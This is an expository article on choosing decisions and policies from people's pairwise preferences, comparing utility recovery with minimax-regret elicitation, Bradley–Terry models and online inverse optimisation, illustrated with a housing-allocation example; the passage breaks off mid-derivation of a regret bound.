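# Minimising regret or recovering utility when choosing decisions and policies from preferences

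## Preferences, utility and regret

Preference-based decision making is the study of how to choose on a person's behalf when the main evidence about their wishes is which options they prefer over others. The problem comes up in recommender systems, the allocation of donor organs and public housing, and the training of language models. People find it fairly easy to pick between two options, but very hard to give every outcome a numerical score that a computer could maximise.

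A designer can use such answers in two ways. *Utility recovery* means estimating the numerical score behind the preferences and then choosing whatever scores highest. The alternative is to look directly for a choice with small *regret*, which is the utility of the best available option minus the utility of the option the system picks. This approach leaves the scores partly or wholly unknown. It can work even though regret is a difference between two of those scores, as a small example shows.

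### Three housing policies

Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, describe a dilemma facing the agency that allocates housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. Over 66,000 people there were homeless on any given night, and only 22,769 housing units had become available over the past year. An allocation policy can aim for efficiency (as few returns to homelessness as possible) or equity (for instance, resources in proportion to need), but improving one often worsens the other. Vayanos and colleagues argue that policy-makers can choose between two candidate policies but would struggle to describe their preferences in full.

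Suppose the agency has three candidate policies, each scored out of ten for efficiency and for equity. These three are the *option set*, the decisions or policies available when the choice is made. Suppose also that a policy's utility to the official in charge is w × efficiency + (1 − w) × equity, where w is between 0 and 1 and nobody knows its value.

| Policy | Efficiency | Equity | Utility | Best when |
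|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 + 8w | w is above 0.625 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | w is between 0.375 and 0.625 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 10 − 8w | w is below 0.375 |

The thresholds come from setting utilities equal. A ties with B when 2 + 8w = 7, and C ties with B when 10 − 8w = 7. B is the right policy both for an official with w = 0.4, who cares more about equity, and for one with w = 0.6, who cares more about efficiency. If an official reliably prefers B to A and B to C, those two answers settle the decision, even though w could still lie anywhere in a quarter of its range. More questions would narrow the estimate of w without changing the choice, as long as these are the only three policies available.

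Real applications have the same structure but more attributes. Vayanos and colleagues consider problems with 10 or 20 attributes, each with an unknown weight. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) applies this set-up to policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients and represents each policy as a list of efficiency and fairness metrics.

### Utility functions

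A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that the order of the numbers matches a person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the standard result that, for a finite set of options, an ordinal utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete (the person can rank any two options, ties allowed) and transitive (someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A).

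Ordinal utility records only the order of the options, so it cannot determine how large a regret is. If someone ranks three options, the scores 7, 6 and 5 represent the ranking, and so do 1000, 6 and 5. The regret of taking the middle option is 1 on the first scale and 994 on the second. Comparing the sizes of regrets requires *cardinal* utility, in which the differences between scores are meaningful.

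The classic way to measure utility uses lotteries. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, assuming she values gambles by their expected utility. The zero point and the unit remain arbitrary. Adding a constant to every utility leaves all regrets unchanged, and doubling every utility doubles them, so a regret of 0.6 can be judged large or small only by comparing it with other differences on the same scale. Comparing utilities between people requires further assumptions, because one traveller may love Cardiff while another with the same ranking merely dislikes it less than the other cities.

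In the housing example, the cardinal scale comes more easily, from assuming that utility is a weighted sum of the two scores. Much depends on that assumption, and most of the practical methods make it or a similar one.

### Policies that act over time

The housing options are themselves rules, which the agency applies to one applicant after another. In general a *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. The usual mathematical setting for policies is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving to each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a *reward function* that gives a score to each step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way, often with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

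return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In a sequential problem, expected return takes the place of utility. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, write it as a sum over state–action pairs, where each pair's reward is multiplied by the discounted frequency with which the policy visits that state and takes that action. A sequential problem with an unknown reward function therefore has exactly the same form as the housing problem, with one attribute for each state–action pair and an unknown weight on each attribute.

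Regan and Boutilier think people would struggle to supply so many weights. Users have trouble putting numbers on the strength of their preferences, they would have to do so for every state and action, and they easily confuse a state's immediate reward with its usefulness for reaching other good states. The paper calls the observability of reward "a convenient fiction" of the reinforcement learning literature.

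### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

In a *pairwise comparison* a person sees two options and reports which they prefer. If the answers were always accurate, each one would simply rule out some utility functions: an official who prefers B to A has a w below 0.625. But people make mistakes, especially when two options are nearly as good as each other, and a method needs some account of the mistakes. One can allow the answers to be wrong by a bounded amount, as Vayanos and colleagues do. The more common route is a probability model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each option i a score rᵢ and sets

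P(i preferred to j) = e^rᵢ / (e^rᵢ + e^rⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in score. For example, an official with w = 0.7 values A at 7.6, B at 7 and C at 4.4. If the scores equal these utilities, she picks A over B about 65% of the time and A over C about 96%.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed answers most likely. When training language models, a neural network called the reward model produces the scores, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes fitting it as pushing the score of the response people preferred above the score of the one they rejected. For sequential tasks, most work scores a stretch of behaviour by summing the rewards along it.

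Only differences enter the formula, so data cannot determine the zero point. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) deals with this by requiring the scores to sum to zero. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, if the model's assumptions hold, the estimated reward converges to the true one up to an additive constant as the number of comparisons grows. The unknown constant does not affect regret, because it cancels out.

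Surprisingly, yes-or-no answers yield a cardinal scale without lotteries. The information about distance comes from the errors, since a 65% split indicates a small gap in utility and a 96% split a large one. If the official never made errors, her answers about A and B would reveal only their order. The recovered distances therefore depend on the assumption that error rates track differences in utility. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this assumption together with transitivity, a single scalar reward and the absence of annotator effects, and adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

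### The two strategies as procedures

Utility recovery runs as follows.

1. Collect comparisons.
2. Assume a form for the utility function and a model of how people answer, and estimate the function from the data.
3. Find the option or policy that maximises the estimate.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) follow these steps for heart transplants in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*. Participants each answer about 40 questions comparing hypothetical outcomes of the whole allocation system. An algorithm turns the answers into weights on the system's objectives, and a separate optimiser then looks for the allocation policy that does best by those weights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same structure. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning of a language model, then fits a reward model to people's comparisons, then trains the language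 model's policy to score well on the reward model.

A typical regret method starts from the same comparisons and treats them differently.

1. Keep the set of all utility functions that fit what the person has said so far.
2. For each option, work out how much it could lose against the best alternative under any function in the set.
3. Pick the option for which this worst loss is smallest.
4. If the loss is still too large, ask a question likely to reduce it, and repeat.

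The procedure can stop while the set is still wide. In the housing example it stops after the two answers in favour of B, because B's regret is then zero for every remaining w.

People who recover utilities also care about regret, because they recover the utility in order to choose well, and regret is a natural measure of whether they did. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons to correct a faulty reward function. Its theoretical guarantee is that total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. That paper uses regret to evaluate the method, whereas in the four steps above regret is also used to choose which option to pick, which question to ask and when to stop asking.

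### What "regret" refers to

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word itself, which has at least four technical uses.

In its basic sense, regret is the loss from one decision. For the official with w = 0.7, choosing B has a regret of 0.6 and choosing C has a regret of 3.2. Only someone who knows w can calculate these numbers. In a bandit problem, a learner picks repeatedly from a fixed list of options and sees some feedback on each pick. Researchers who study these problems use the term *simple regret* when they count only the loss from the last choice and not the losses from earlier experiments.

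*Maximum regret* is the largest regret an option could have under any utility function consistent with what is known. It does not depend on the true w, so a system can compute it in advance and offer it as a guarantee. If a policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy beats it by more than δ under any candidate reward function. The *minimax regret* rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regan and Boutilier trace the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

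*Cumulative regret* adds up the losses over a series of decisions, including those made as experiments. An agency that tries out each housing policy on real applicants has reason to care about this total, while one that only runs surveys before it commits can consider just the loss from its final choice, or simple regret. The two aims conflict. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck and Munos, 2008) proves a lower bound on simple regret that rises as cumulative regret falls. Roughly, a learner that rarely tries options that seem inferior learns little about them, which makes its final recommendation worse.

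The remaining technical use of "regret" is in models of how people answer preference questions. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people who compare two stretches of behaviour judge how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour, instead of adding up the rewards in each. They use this model to recover a reward function, so a paper that frequently mentions regret can still be about recovering utility. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to language models and note in a footnote that their regret differs from the usual quantity in online learning.

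Psychologists study regret as an emotion, and how people's dread of it affects their choices. This is a fifth meaning of the word, and none of the technical meanings requires anyone to feel the emotion.

### Regret with and without a utility function

Many regret methods assume, as firmly as recovery methods do, that a utility function exists. Regan and Boutilier assume that their set of reward functions contains the true one, and Vayanos and colleagues assume a linear utility with some noise. These methods don't need to identify the utility function precisely, but evidence that people have no coherent utility function would be a problem for them too.

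Good decisions need not reveal the utility behind them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer watching an agent that is still learning to act well. The observer knows only that the agent's average regret tends to zero. In general, the observer can infer only which action the agent prefers in each state. For example, someone who sees the official settle on B learns that w is between 0.375 and 0.625 but cannot narrow the range further.

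Other regret methods assume no utility function. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) start from a table of how often each option beats each other option. They do not require these preferences to be transitive, because a population's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each member's own preferences are consistent. No single score can represent a cycle, so "the best option" may be undefined. They instead use the *von Neumann winner*, a probability mix of options that no option beats more than half the time. Such a mix always exists.

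Regret in this setting is measured in probability rather than utility. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) gives a common definition for the case where one option counts as optimal. The regret of any other option is the probability that the optimal one beats it, minus one half. An official with w = 0.63 who never makes a mistake picks A over B every time, so B has a regret of 0.5, the highest this definition allows, even though its utility to her is only 0.04 lower (7 compared with 7.04).

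## Choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret

Savage discussed the minimax regret rule in the early 1950s, before it was applied to preferences. The problem then was how to act without knowing the state of the world. For example, a farmer might have to choose a crop without any probabilities for the weather.

When a system chooses on someone's behalf, the unknown is that person's utility function. Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, applied minimax regret to this case and remarked that decision analysts appeared not to have done so before. Unlike a farmer, who can only wait for the weather, a system can ask people what they prefer, and much of the later work concerns which questions to ask.

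*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) applied the method to products and systems with many possible configurations, where hard constraints determine which are feasible. Between 2009 and 2011, Regan and Boutilier extended it to policies for acting over time.

### The calculation

Let U be the set of utility functions that fit everything the person has said so far. For two options x and y, the *pairwise maximum regret* is the most that the system could lose by choosing x when y was available:

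PMR(x, y) = max over u in U of [u(y) − u(x)]

In these terms, maximum regret (MR) and minimax regret (MMR) are:

MR(x) = max over y of PMR(x, y)

MMR = min over x of MR(x)

Suppose the housing official has answered no questions, so w could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Policy A falls short of C by (10 − 8w) − (2 + 8w) = 8 − 16w, which is largest, at 8, when w = 0. By symmetry, C falls short of A by as much as 8, when w = 1. Policy B falls short of A by 3 if w = 1 and of C by 3 if w = 0. The rule therefore picks B, because its maximum regret of 3 is the smallest.

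Only the two ends of the interval needed checking, because every difference in utility is a straight line in w. Something similar holds with many attributes. If x is a list of attribute scores and u a list of weights, utility is u · x, the sum of each score times its weight. An official who prefers x to y then supplies the linear inequality u · (x − y) ≥ 0. Together with some initial bounds on the weights, the answers cut out a *polytope*, a region with flat sides, and PMR(x, y) is the solution of a linear program:

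maximise u · (y − x), subject to u lying in the polytope.

Computers solve such programs quickly. Each ordered pair of options needs one, so a choice among 25 policies takes 600.

These inequalities assume that the official never makes a mistake. To allow for mistakes, Vayanos and colleagues replace the zero in the inequality for question k with −εₖ, where εₖ is a non-negative error, and require the sum of the errors to stay below a budget Γ. An official can then contradict their own weights when two policies are close, but cannot repeatedly do so by a wide margin. A bigger budget enlarges the region of possible weights and weakens the guarantee on regret.

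### Asking until the regret is small enough

Each answer removes utility functions from U, so the minimax regret can never go up. The table shows an example in which an official first answers that they prefer A to C, then that they prefer A to B.

| Answers so far | Possible w | Max. regret of A | Max. regret of B | Max. regret of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 8 | 3 | 8 | B |
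| A over C | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | A |
| A over C, A over B | 0.625 to 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 | A |

After the second answer, A is certainly optimal, although the agency knows only that w exceeds 0.625. An agency that could tolerate a loss of 1 would have stopped after the first answer. If the official had preferred B to A in the second question, w would lie between 0.5 and 0.625 and B would certainly be optimal. Two well-chosen questions settle this decision whatever the value of w, as long as the answers are accurate.

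Choosing good questions is hard. Wang and Boutilier ask the user to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst otherwise. If the user prefers the certain outcome, its utility is above l, on a scale where the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has 1. They compared three ways to pick the next question, all of which look only one question ahead.

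The most cautious way to choose a question is to pick the one that leaves the smallest maximum regret after its less helpful answer. In the housing example this means opening with "A or C?", which leaves a maximum regret of 1 either way. "A or B?" leaves 0 if the official says A, but 2 if she says B. The choice would then be C, even though she prefers B to A, because w could still be anywhere below 0.625. Another way is to average the maximum regret over the two answers, which makes the two questions tie. The last is to weight each answer by its probability. If every w is equally likely, "A or C?" leaves an expected maximum regret of 1 and "A or B?" leaves 1.25.

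Wang and Boutilier tested the three strategies on a simulated bidder with 27 possible bids and eight possible outcomes, over 40 runs. The cautious strategy did very poorly. It stopped after at most five questions, with an average guarantee of only 0.8, because every question it could ask had at least one answer that would not help. Averaging also tended to stall, and its guarantee was still 0.18 after 40 questions. Weighting by probability brought the guarantee below 0.1 within 20 questions, and the simulated bidders' actual regret fell below 0.1 after five.

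That winning strategy needs a probability distribution over utility functions, although minimax regret is meant to work without one. Wang and Boutilier use the distribution only to pick questions, not to evaluate decisions. If the distribution is wrong, the user may have to answer more questions, but the guarantee on the final choice still holds.

### Policies that act over time

For a Markov decision process, let f list a policy's discounted state–action frequencies and r the rewards, so that its expected return is r · f. The same three definitions then combine into

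MMR = min over f, max over g, max over r of (r · g − r · f),

where f and g range over all achievable policies and r over all reward functions consistent with what is known. Regan and Boutilier describe this as a game. The system picks a policy f, and an imagined opponent answers with the reward function r and rival policy g that make f look worst.

There are far too many policies to compare in pairs. The usual shortcut for Markov decision processes, dynamic programming, works through the problem one step at a time, and it fails here because it would let the opponent switch to a different reward function at each step. Regan and Boutilier instead build up a short list of the opponent's best replies. The housing example shows how this works:

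1. The system tries A. The opponent's best reply is C with w = 0, which beats A by 8.
2. With only that reply on the list, C seems to have no regret at all, so the system tries C. The opponent replies with A and w = 1, which beats C by 8.
3. Against both replies B does best, losing 3 to each. The opponent has no reply to B worth more than 3, so the search ends.

In their 2009 experiments, they asked questions of the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", with b at the midpoint of that reward's current range, so each answer halved the range. They compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. One chose the reward with the widest remaining range, which is a simple way to learn the whole reward function. The other multiplied each range by how often the current policy, or the opponent's, takes that action in that state, and chose the reward with the largest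 product. This method ignores rewards that neither policy collects, because they don't affect the regret between the two policies.

The methods were tested on 20 random problems, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The method that followed the current policy needed fewer than 100 questions on average, or under two per reward, to bring maximum regret to zero and so find a provably optimal policy. Most of the reward function was still uncertain at that point, with the ranges at 67.8% of their original total length. Asking about the widest range shrank the total to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

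A larger test, with 900 state–action pairs, involved dividing computing resources between two servers. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which concerned only 12% of the pairs. In both tests, a computer answered the questions without error from a known reward function. Asking about the widest range is a crude form of utility recovery. The results therefore show that learning the reward precisely can be wasteful, but they don't show how a good recovery method would compare.

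### The computational cost

Finding the opponent's best reply is the slow part, because it requires optimising over a reward function and a policy at once. Regan and Boutilier's exact method uses a yes-or-no variable for every state–action pair and is feasible only for small problems. Letting those variables take fractional values made the method much faster, with an average error in minimax regret well under 10%. Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no method is likely to solve every large instance quickly.

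Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, found a faster way to compute the opponent's best reply. A policy is *nondominated* if it is optimal under at least one reward function that is still possible. The opponent needs only nondominated policies, so a system with a list of them can find the best reply by solving a small linear program for each. On tiny problems, this took about a tenth of the time.

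The list of nondominated policies can be very long, though, and its length depends mostly on the number of unknown parameters in the reward function. In problems with 64 states, two parameters gave about two policies on average, while eight gave about 6,100, which took over 22 hours to compile. Increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 with a simple reward function only lengthened the list from about three policies to eleven.

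A partial list of policies is often enough. If leaving policies out lowers the best achievable value by at most ε under every reward function, the chosen policy's maximum regret is within 2ε of the true minimum. In problems with 256 states and six reward parameters, 500 policies kept the relative error below 2%. After less than two hours of preparation, the system could recompute regret in under 0.4 seconds.

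The user's answers also shorten the list of policies, because they rule out reward functions and some policies are not optimal under any that remain. (Once the housing official prefers A to C, policy C is no longer optimal for any possible w.) Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, drop such policies during questioning and add others in their place. They tested this on a model of a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The system must balance progress on the task against delay and the intrusiveness of its prompts, and a caregiver would have to supply the 12 unknown reward values.

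With a fixed list containing fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies, regret stopped falling after about 40 questions, at 18% of its starting level. When the system updated the list in the ten seconds or so that a user might take to answer, it found the optimal policy after about 60 questions. The computational objection is therefore serious for reward functions with many unknown parameters, but much weaker when there are only a dozen or so. A modern reward model is a neural network with a vast number of parameters, and none of these methods comes close to that scale.

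### Comparisons with methods that estimate the weights

Many systems pick questions to learn as much as possible about the weights, which can mean asking about differences that don't affect the decision. Suppose the housing official has preferred A to C, so that w is between 0.5 and 1. Asking whether w is above 0.75 would halve this interval. But if w is below 0.75, either A or B could still be worse than the other by 1, so the decision remains open. Asking whether w is above 0.625 splits the interval less evenly but always settles the decision.

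Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, make this argument for robots that learn the weights of a cost function from a user's repeated choices between behaviours. Earlier methods chose alternatives that would reduce uncertainty about the weights, but different weights can lead to the same optimal behaviour. Wilde and colleagues instead choose the question that most reduces the maximum error ratio among the possible solutions, measuring regret as a ratio rather than a difference. In their simulations, this method learned more efficiently than the leading alternatives and gave users easier questions. They also found, perhaps surprisingly, that judging the learning by the similarity of the resulting behaviours, rather than of the weights, led to better predictions in new scenarios.

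In the Los Angeles housing study, Vayanos and colleagues used records of 22,165 single adults from 16 homelessness services areas to estimate how 25 alternative allocation policies would have performed. Each policy was a short decision tree that used a person's characteristics to set their chances of getting permanent supportive housing, short-term rental assistance or services alone. Each had 17 attributes, including effectiveness, measured as the expected number of people still housed a year later. Two others measured how easy the tree was to interpret, and the remaining 14 measured fairness by race, gender and age.

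They tested two versions of the method. In the first, all the questions had to be fixed in advance, and one optimised question gave a lower worst-case regret than ten random ones on average. In the second, each question could depend on earlier answers. They simulated 50 officials with random weights and compared the method with random questions and four methods from the literature. The regret method did best throughout. After seven questions, it always recommended the official's favourite policy if the answers contained no errors, and one of the official's top six if they did.

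The size of the regret method's advantage depends on the measure. In Vayanos and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, its average guaranteed regret was 0.31 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.41 for the best rival. The recommended item's average position in the user's true ranking was 1.72 for the regret method and 1.95 for that rival, a proportionally smaller improvement. The ranking is the more informative result, because a method designed to minimise worst-case regret would be expected to beat its rivals on worst-case regret.

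These tests used only simulated housing officials, whose utilities were linear, as the method assumes. Vayanos and colleagues left trials with real policy-makers for later. They also tested the method with wrong assumptions about how error-prone the answers were, and the recommendations got only slightly worse.

*Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu, 2020) uses data from the US kidney allocation system to recommend policies to the officials who run it. About 95,000 people in the country were waiting for a donor kidney in 2019, and 23,401 transplants took place. In the paper's set-up, policy-makers rate individual policies on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of comparing pairs. To keep the calculation manageable, the method prepares a few candidate recommendations in advance and picks the best one based on the ratings.

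### Options that change the choice without being chosen

A long-standing objection to minimax regret is that its choice between two options can depend on a third. In the housing example without C, if w can be anywhere between 0 and 1, A's utility can fall up to 5 below B's, and B's can fall up to 3 below A's, so the rule picks B. Suppose we then add a policy E that scores 13 for efficiency (beyond the original ten-point scale) and 0 for equity, for a utility of 13w. A's maximum regret is still 5, but B's rises to 6 because E's utility is 6 higher than B's at w = 1. E's own maximum regret is 7, so the rule now picks A.

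This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that someone who prefers B to A when those are the only policies should not switch to A because of an extra policy that they then reject. In practice, a member of staff who favoured A could also get their way by putting E on the agenda.

A defender of Savage's rule can reply that E is relevant even if nobody chooses it. Regret measures what the official gives up, and she gives up more by choosing B when E is available. Whether this is convincing depends on whether one thinks missed opportunities matter in themselves. If only the quality of the chosen policy matters, adding E gives us no new information about A or B.

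Two other rules avoid the problem. *Maximin* picks the option with the best worst-case utility. B's worst case is 7, A's is 2 and E's is 0, so maximin picks B with or without E. A Bayesian puts probabilities on w and maximises expected utility. If every w is equally likely, the expected utilities are 7 for B, 6.5 for E and 6 for A, so this rule also picks B with or without E. Savage's own theory of rational choice, which he set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), is Bayesian and requires a single ranking of the options that does not depend on which others are available.

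The objection is much weaker when the system can keep asking questions. Suppose it chooses only once maximum regret is at most some threshold τ. If it picks B when only A and B are available, then A is better than B by at most τ. If it picks A from a longer list, then B is better than A by at most τ. Any reversal is therefore between two options whose true utilities differ by at most τ. In the example, adding E raised the minimax regret from 3 to 5, so a system with a threshold of 1 would have had to ask more questions with or without E. A reversal between options that differ by more than τ can occur only if the system has to choose while maximum regret is still above τ, for instance because the official has run out of time.

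### The scale of utility

Minimax regret compares a loss under one utility function with a loss under another, so it needs a common unit for both. In the housing example, the unit comes from the convention that the weights add up to 1, but other conventions fit the official's preferences equally well. For example, fixing the weight on equity at 1 and setting the weight on efficiency to k = w / (1 − w) ranks the policies the same way for every w below 1.

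The choice of convention can change the decision. Suppose w is between 0.2 and 0.8. On the original scale, the maximum regret is 1.4 for B and 4.8 for both A and C, so the rule picks B. On the new scale, k is between 0.25 and 4, and the utilities are 10k + 2 for A, 7k + 7 for B and 2k + 10 for C. The maximum regrets are then 6 for A, 7 for B and 24 for C, so the rule picks A. The decision changes because the new scale stretches the differences in utility at high values of w, where A does well.

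The choices made by maximin and Bayesian expected utility also depend on the scale. Maximin picks B on the original scale and C on the new one. A Bayesian who thinks w is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 picks B on the original scale and A on the new one. All three rules add up or compare utilities across different hypotheses about the official, which raises the same difficulty as comparing utilities between people.

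Published methods fix the scale in various ways. Wang and Boutilier give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0 under every hypothesis. Vayanos and colleagues mention several possibilities, such as making the weights sum to 1 or giving a benchmark option a utility of 1. Wilde and colleagues use an error ratio, which has the advantage of staying the same when a cost function is multiplied by a constant, though it changes when a constant is added. None of these choices is uniquely correct. A maximum regret of zero does not depend on the scale, because an option that is optimal under every remaining utility function stays optimal however those functions are stretched. The scale therefore matters most to an agency that stops asking questions before maximum regret reaches zero, and that agency should check whether a different convention would change its decision.

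### Pessimism

The remaining objection is that the choice depends on the worst w even if that w is very unlikely. Minimax regret is still much less pessimistic than maximin. Suppose policy F scores 10 for efficiency and 1 for equity, and policy G scores 2 and 1.5. Maximin picks G, because its worst case is 1.5 and F's is 1. This avoids a possible loss of half a point at w = 0 but allows a loss of 8 points at w = 1. Minimax regret picks F. It counts a low utility against a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same weights.

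Maximin suits someone who needs to secure a minimum level of utility, but the evidence on how much they give up by using it is mixed. In Regan and Boutilier's 2009 tests, questions based on minimax regret eventually led to policies with better worst-case utility than questions based on maximin did, even though maximin optimises worst-case utility. Vayanos and colleagues found the expected trade-off. Their regret-based questions achieved a lower normalised worst-case regret than their maximin questions (0.53 against 0.58), but also a lower worst-case utility (0.75 against 0.84). The results probably differ because Regan and Boutilier chose questions under both criteria with a rule of thumb that worked poorly with maximin, while Vayanos and colleagues optimised the questions for each criterion separately. On Vayanos and colleagues' figures, maximin is the better choice for an agency that cares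 mainly about worst-case utility.

A Bayesian would object to both rules. If past experience suggests that officials' weights on efficiency average 0.7, A has an expected utility of 7.6 and B has 7, so the agency should choose A before asking anything. Under minimax regret, which doesn't use this information, the agency would choose B. When the probabilities are reliable and the agency faces many similar decisions, the Bayesian choice will do better on average. But maximising expected utility doesn't limit the loss to an official with unusual priorities, and an official with w = 0 would give up 8 points if the agency chose A.

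The pessimism affects the guarantee more than the decisions. For the official with w = 0.7, choosing B at the start has a maximum regret of 3 but an actual regret of only 0.6. In Regan and Boutilier's random problems, the system had near-optimal policies after fewer than 50 questions and needed the rest to prove that they were good. Using a prior to choose questions can shorten this process, and the guarantee still holds. Wang and Boutilier tested this on a flight-booking task, with users' utilities drawn from a narrow distribution. When the system chose questions using a rough approximation of that distribution, actual regret fell to zero within four questions in every run. Regret still fell very quickly with a uniform prior, even though that prior was badly wrong.

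## Keeping total regret small while learning from a person's choices

The methods in the previous section ask hypothetical questions before the system decides anything. Many systems have to make decisions from the start and learn from how the person responds, so the natural measure is cumulative regret. Several papers from August to November 2026 prove that cumulative regret can stay below a fixed limit however many decisions the system makes. An older result about learning from demonstrations already contains the main idea.

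### Matching an expert's behaviour

*Apprenticeship learning* is the task of acting about as well as an expert after watching the expert act, without access to the reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights u. For a policy π, let μ(π) list the expected discounted total of each feature along the way. The policy's expected return is then u · μ(π). If the expert's totals are μ_E, the loss from following π instead of the expert is

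u · μ_E − u · μ(π) = u · (μ_E − μ(π)) ≤ |u| × |μ_E − μ(π)|,

where the bars denote the length of a vector and the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If |u| is at most 1 and the policy matches the expert's features to within a distance ε, the loss is at most ε. This holds for every possible u at once, so the system doesn't need to know which one is correct.

For example, suppose an official's own housing policy scores 7 for efficiency and 7 for equity, and the system finds a policy that scores 7.2 and 6.9. If the official puts weight w on efficiency and 1 − w on equity, the loss from using the system's policy is 0.1 − 0.3w. This is never more than 0.1, and the system's policy is better when w is above a third.

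Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses reward functions only to generate policies, and the true reward function need not be among those it tries. It picks the reward weights under which the expert most outperforms every policy found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the expert's advantage is at most ε under any weights. It then returns a mix of these policies.

The guarantee compares the system with the expert, so it limits regret only if the expert acts optimally. It also fails if the expert cares about something missing from the list of features, such as how far people must move from their jobs.

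### One choice per round

Matching averages works when the expert and the system face the same situation, but the available options often change. *Online inverse linear optimisation* covers this case. Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, describes learning from such choices as the one-step form of apprenticeship learning. Each round has three steps:

1. An option set arrives, with each option described by d attributes.
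2. The learner recommends an option x.
3. The person picks the option y that is best by their own weights u, and the learner sees this choice.

The regret for the round is u · (y − x). The learner never sees the weights, the utility of any option or the size of its loss. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, compare the learner to a medical resident who proposes a treatment for each patient and then sees what the attending physician chooses. The housing agency would be in the same position if there were new candidate policies each month and the official always made the final choice.

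Most of the results below scale the weights and the options to have length at most 1, so the largest possible loss in one round is 2. They also allow an adversary to choose each option set after seeing everything that has happened so far.

Seeing the best option is very informative. In the related linear bandit problem, the learner sees only a noisy score for the option it picked, and no method can guarantee a total regret below order d√T after T rounds. ("Order" here means up to a constant factor.)

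### A bound from ordinary online learning

A *proper learner* chooses an estimate û of the weights before it receives the current options, then recommends the option that scores highest under û. An *improper learner* can use the past choices and the current options in any other way.

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider (2017) found a way to analyse proper learners with standard tools. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, restate the argument. In each round, assign any list of weights v the loss v · (x − y), which is the margin by which v favours the recommendation over the person's choice. The estimate's loss exceeds the true weights' loss by

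(û − u) · (x − y) = û · (x − y) + u · (y − x).

Neither part on the right can be negative. The recommendation x is the best option according to û, so û · (x − y) is at least zero. The person's choice y is the best option according to u, so u · (y − x) is at least zero too. The second part is the regret, so the regret is never larger than the left-hand side.

Suppose the learner's estimate of w is 0.7 and the official's true w is 0.4. The learner recommends A from the original three housing policies, and the official picks B. A leads B by 0.6 under the estimate (7.6 compared with 7), but B leads A by 1.8 under the true weights (7 compared with 5.2). The left-hand side is the sum of these two gaps, 2.4, of which 1.8 is regret.

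Online learning algorithms keep the sum of the left-hand side small for any sequence of rounds. The simplest is gradient descent, which subtracts η(x − y) from the estimate after each round, for some small step size η. In the example, it lowers the weight on efficiency by 3η and raises the weight on equity by 5η. Expanding the square gives

|new û − u|² ≤ |û − u|² − 2η(û − u) · (x − y) + η²|x − y|².

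A large gap in loss therefore moves the estimate closer to the truth. Let D be the initial distance between the estimate and the truth, and K the largest distance between two options in the same set. Adding up T rounds, and using the fact that a squared distance cannot fall below zero, gives

total regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηK²T/2.

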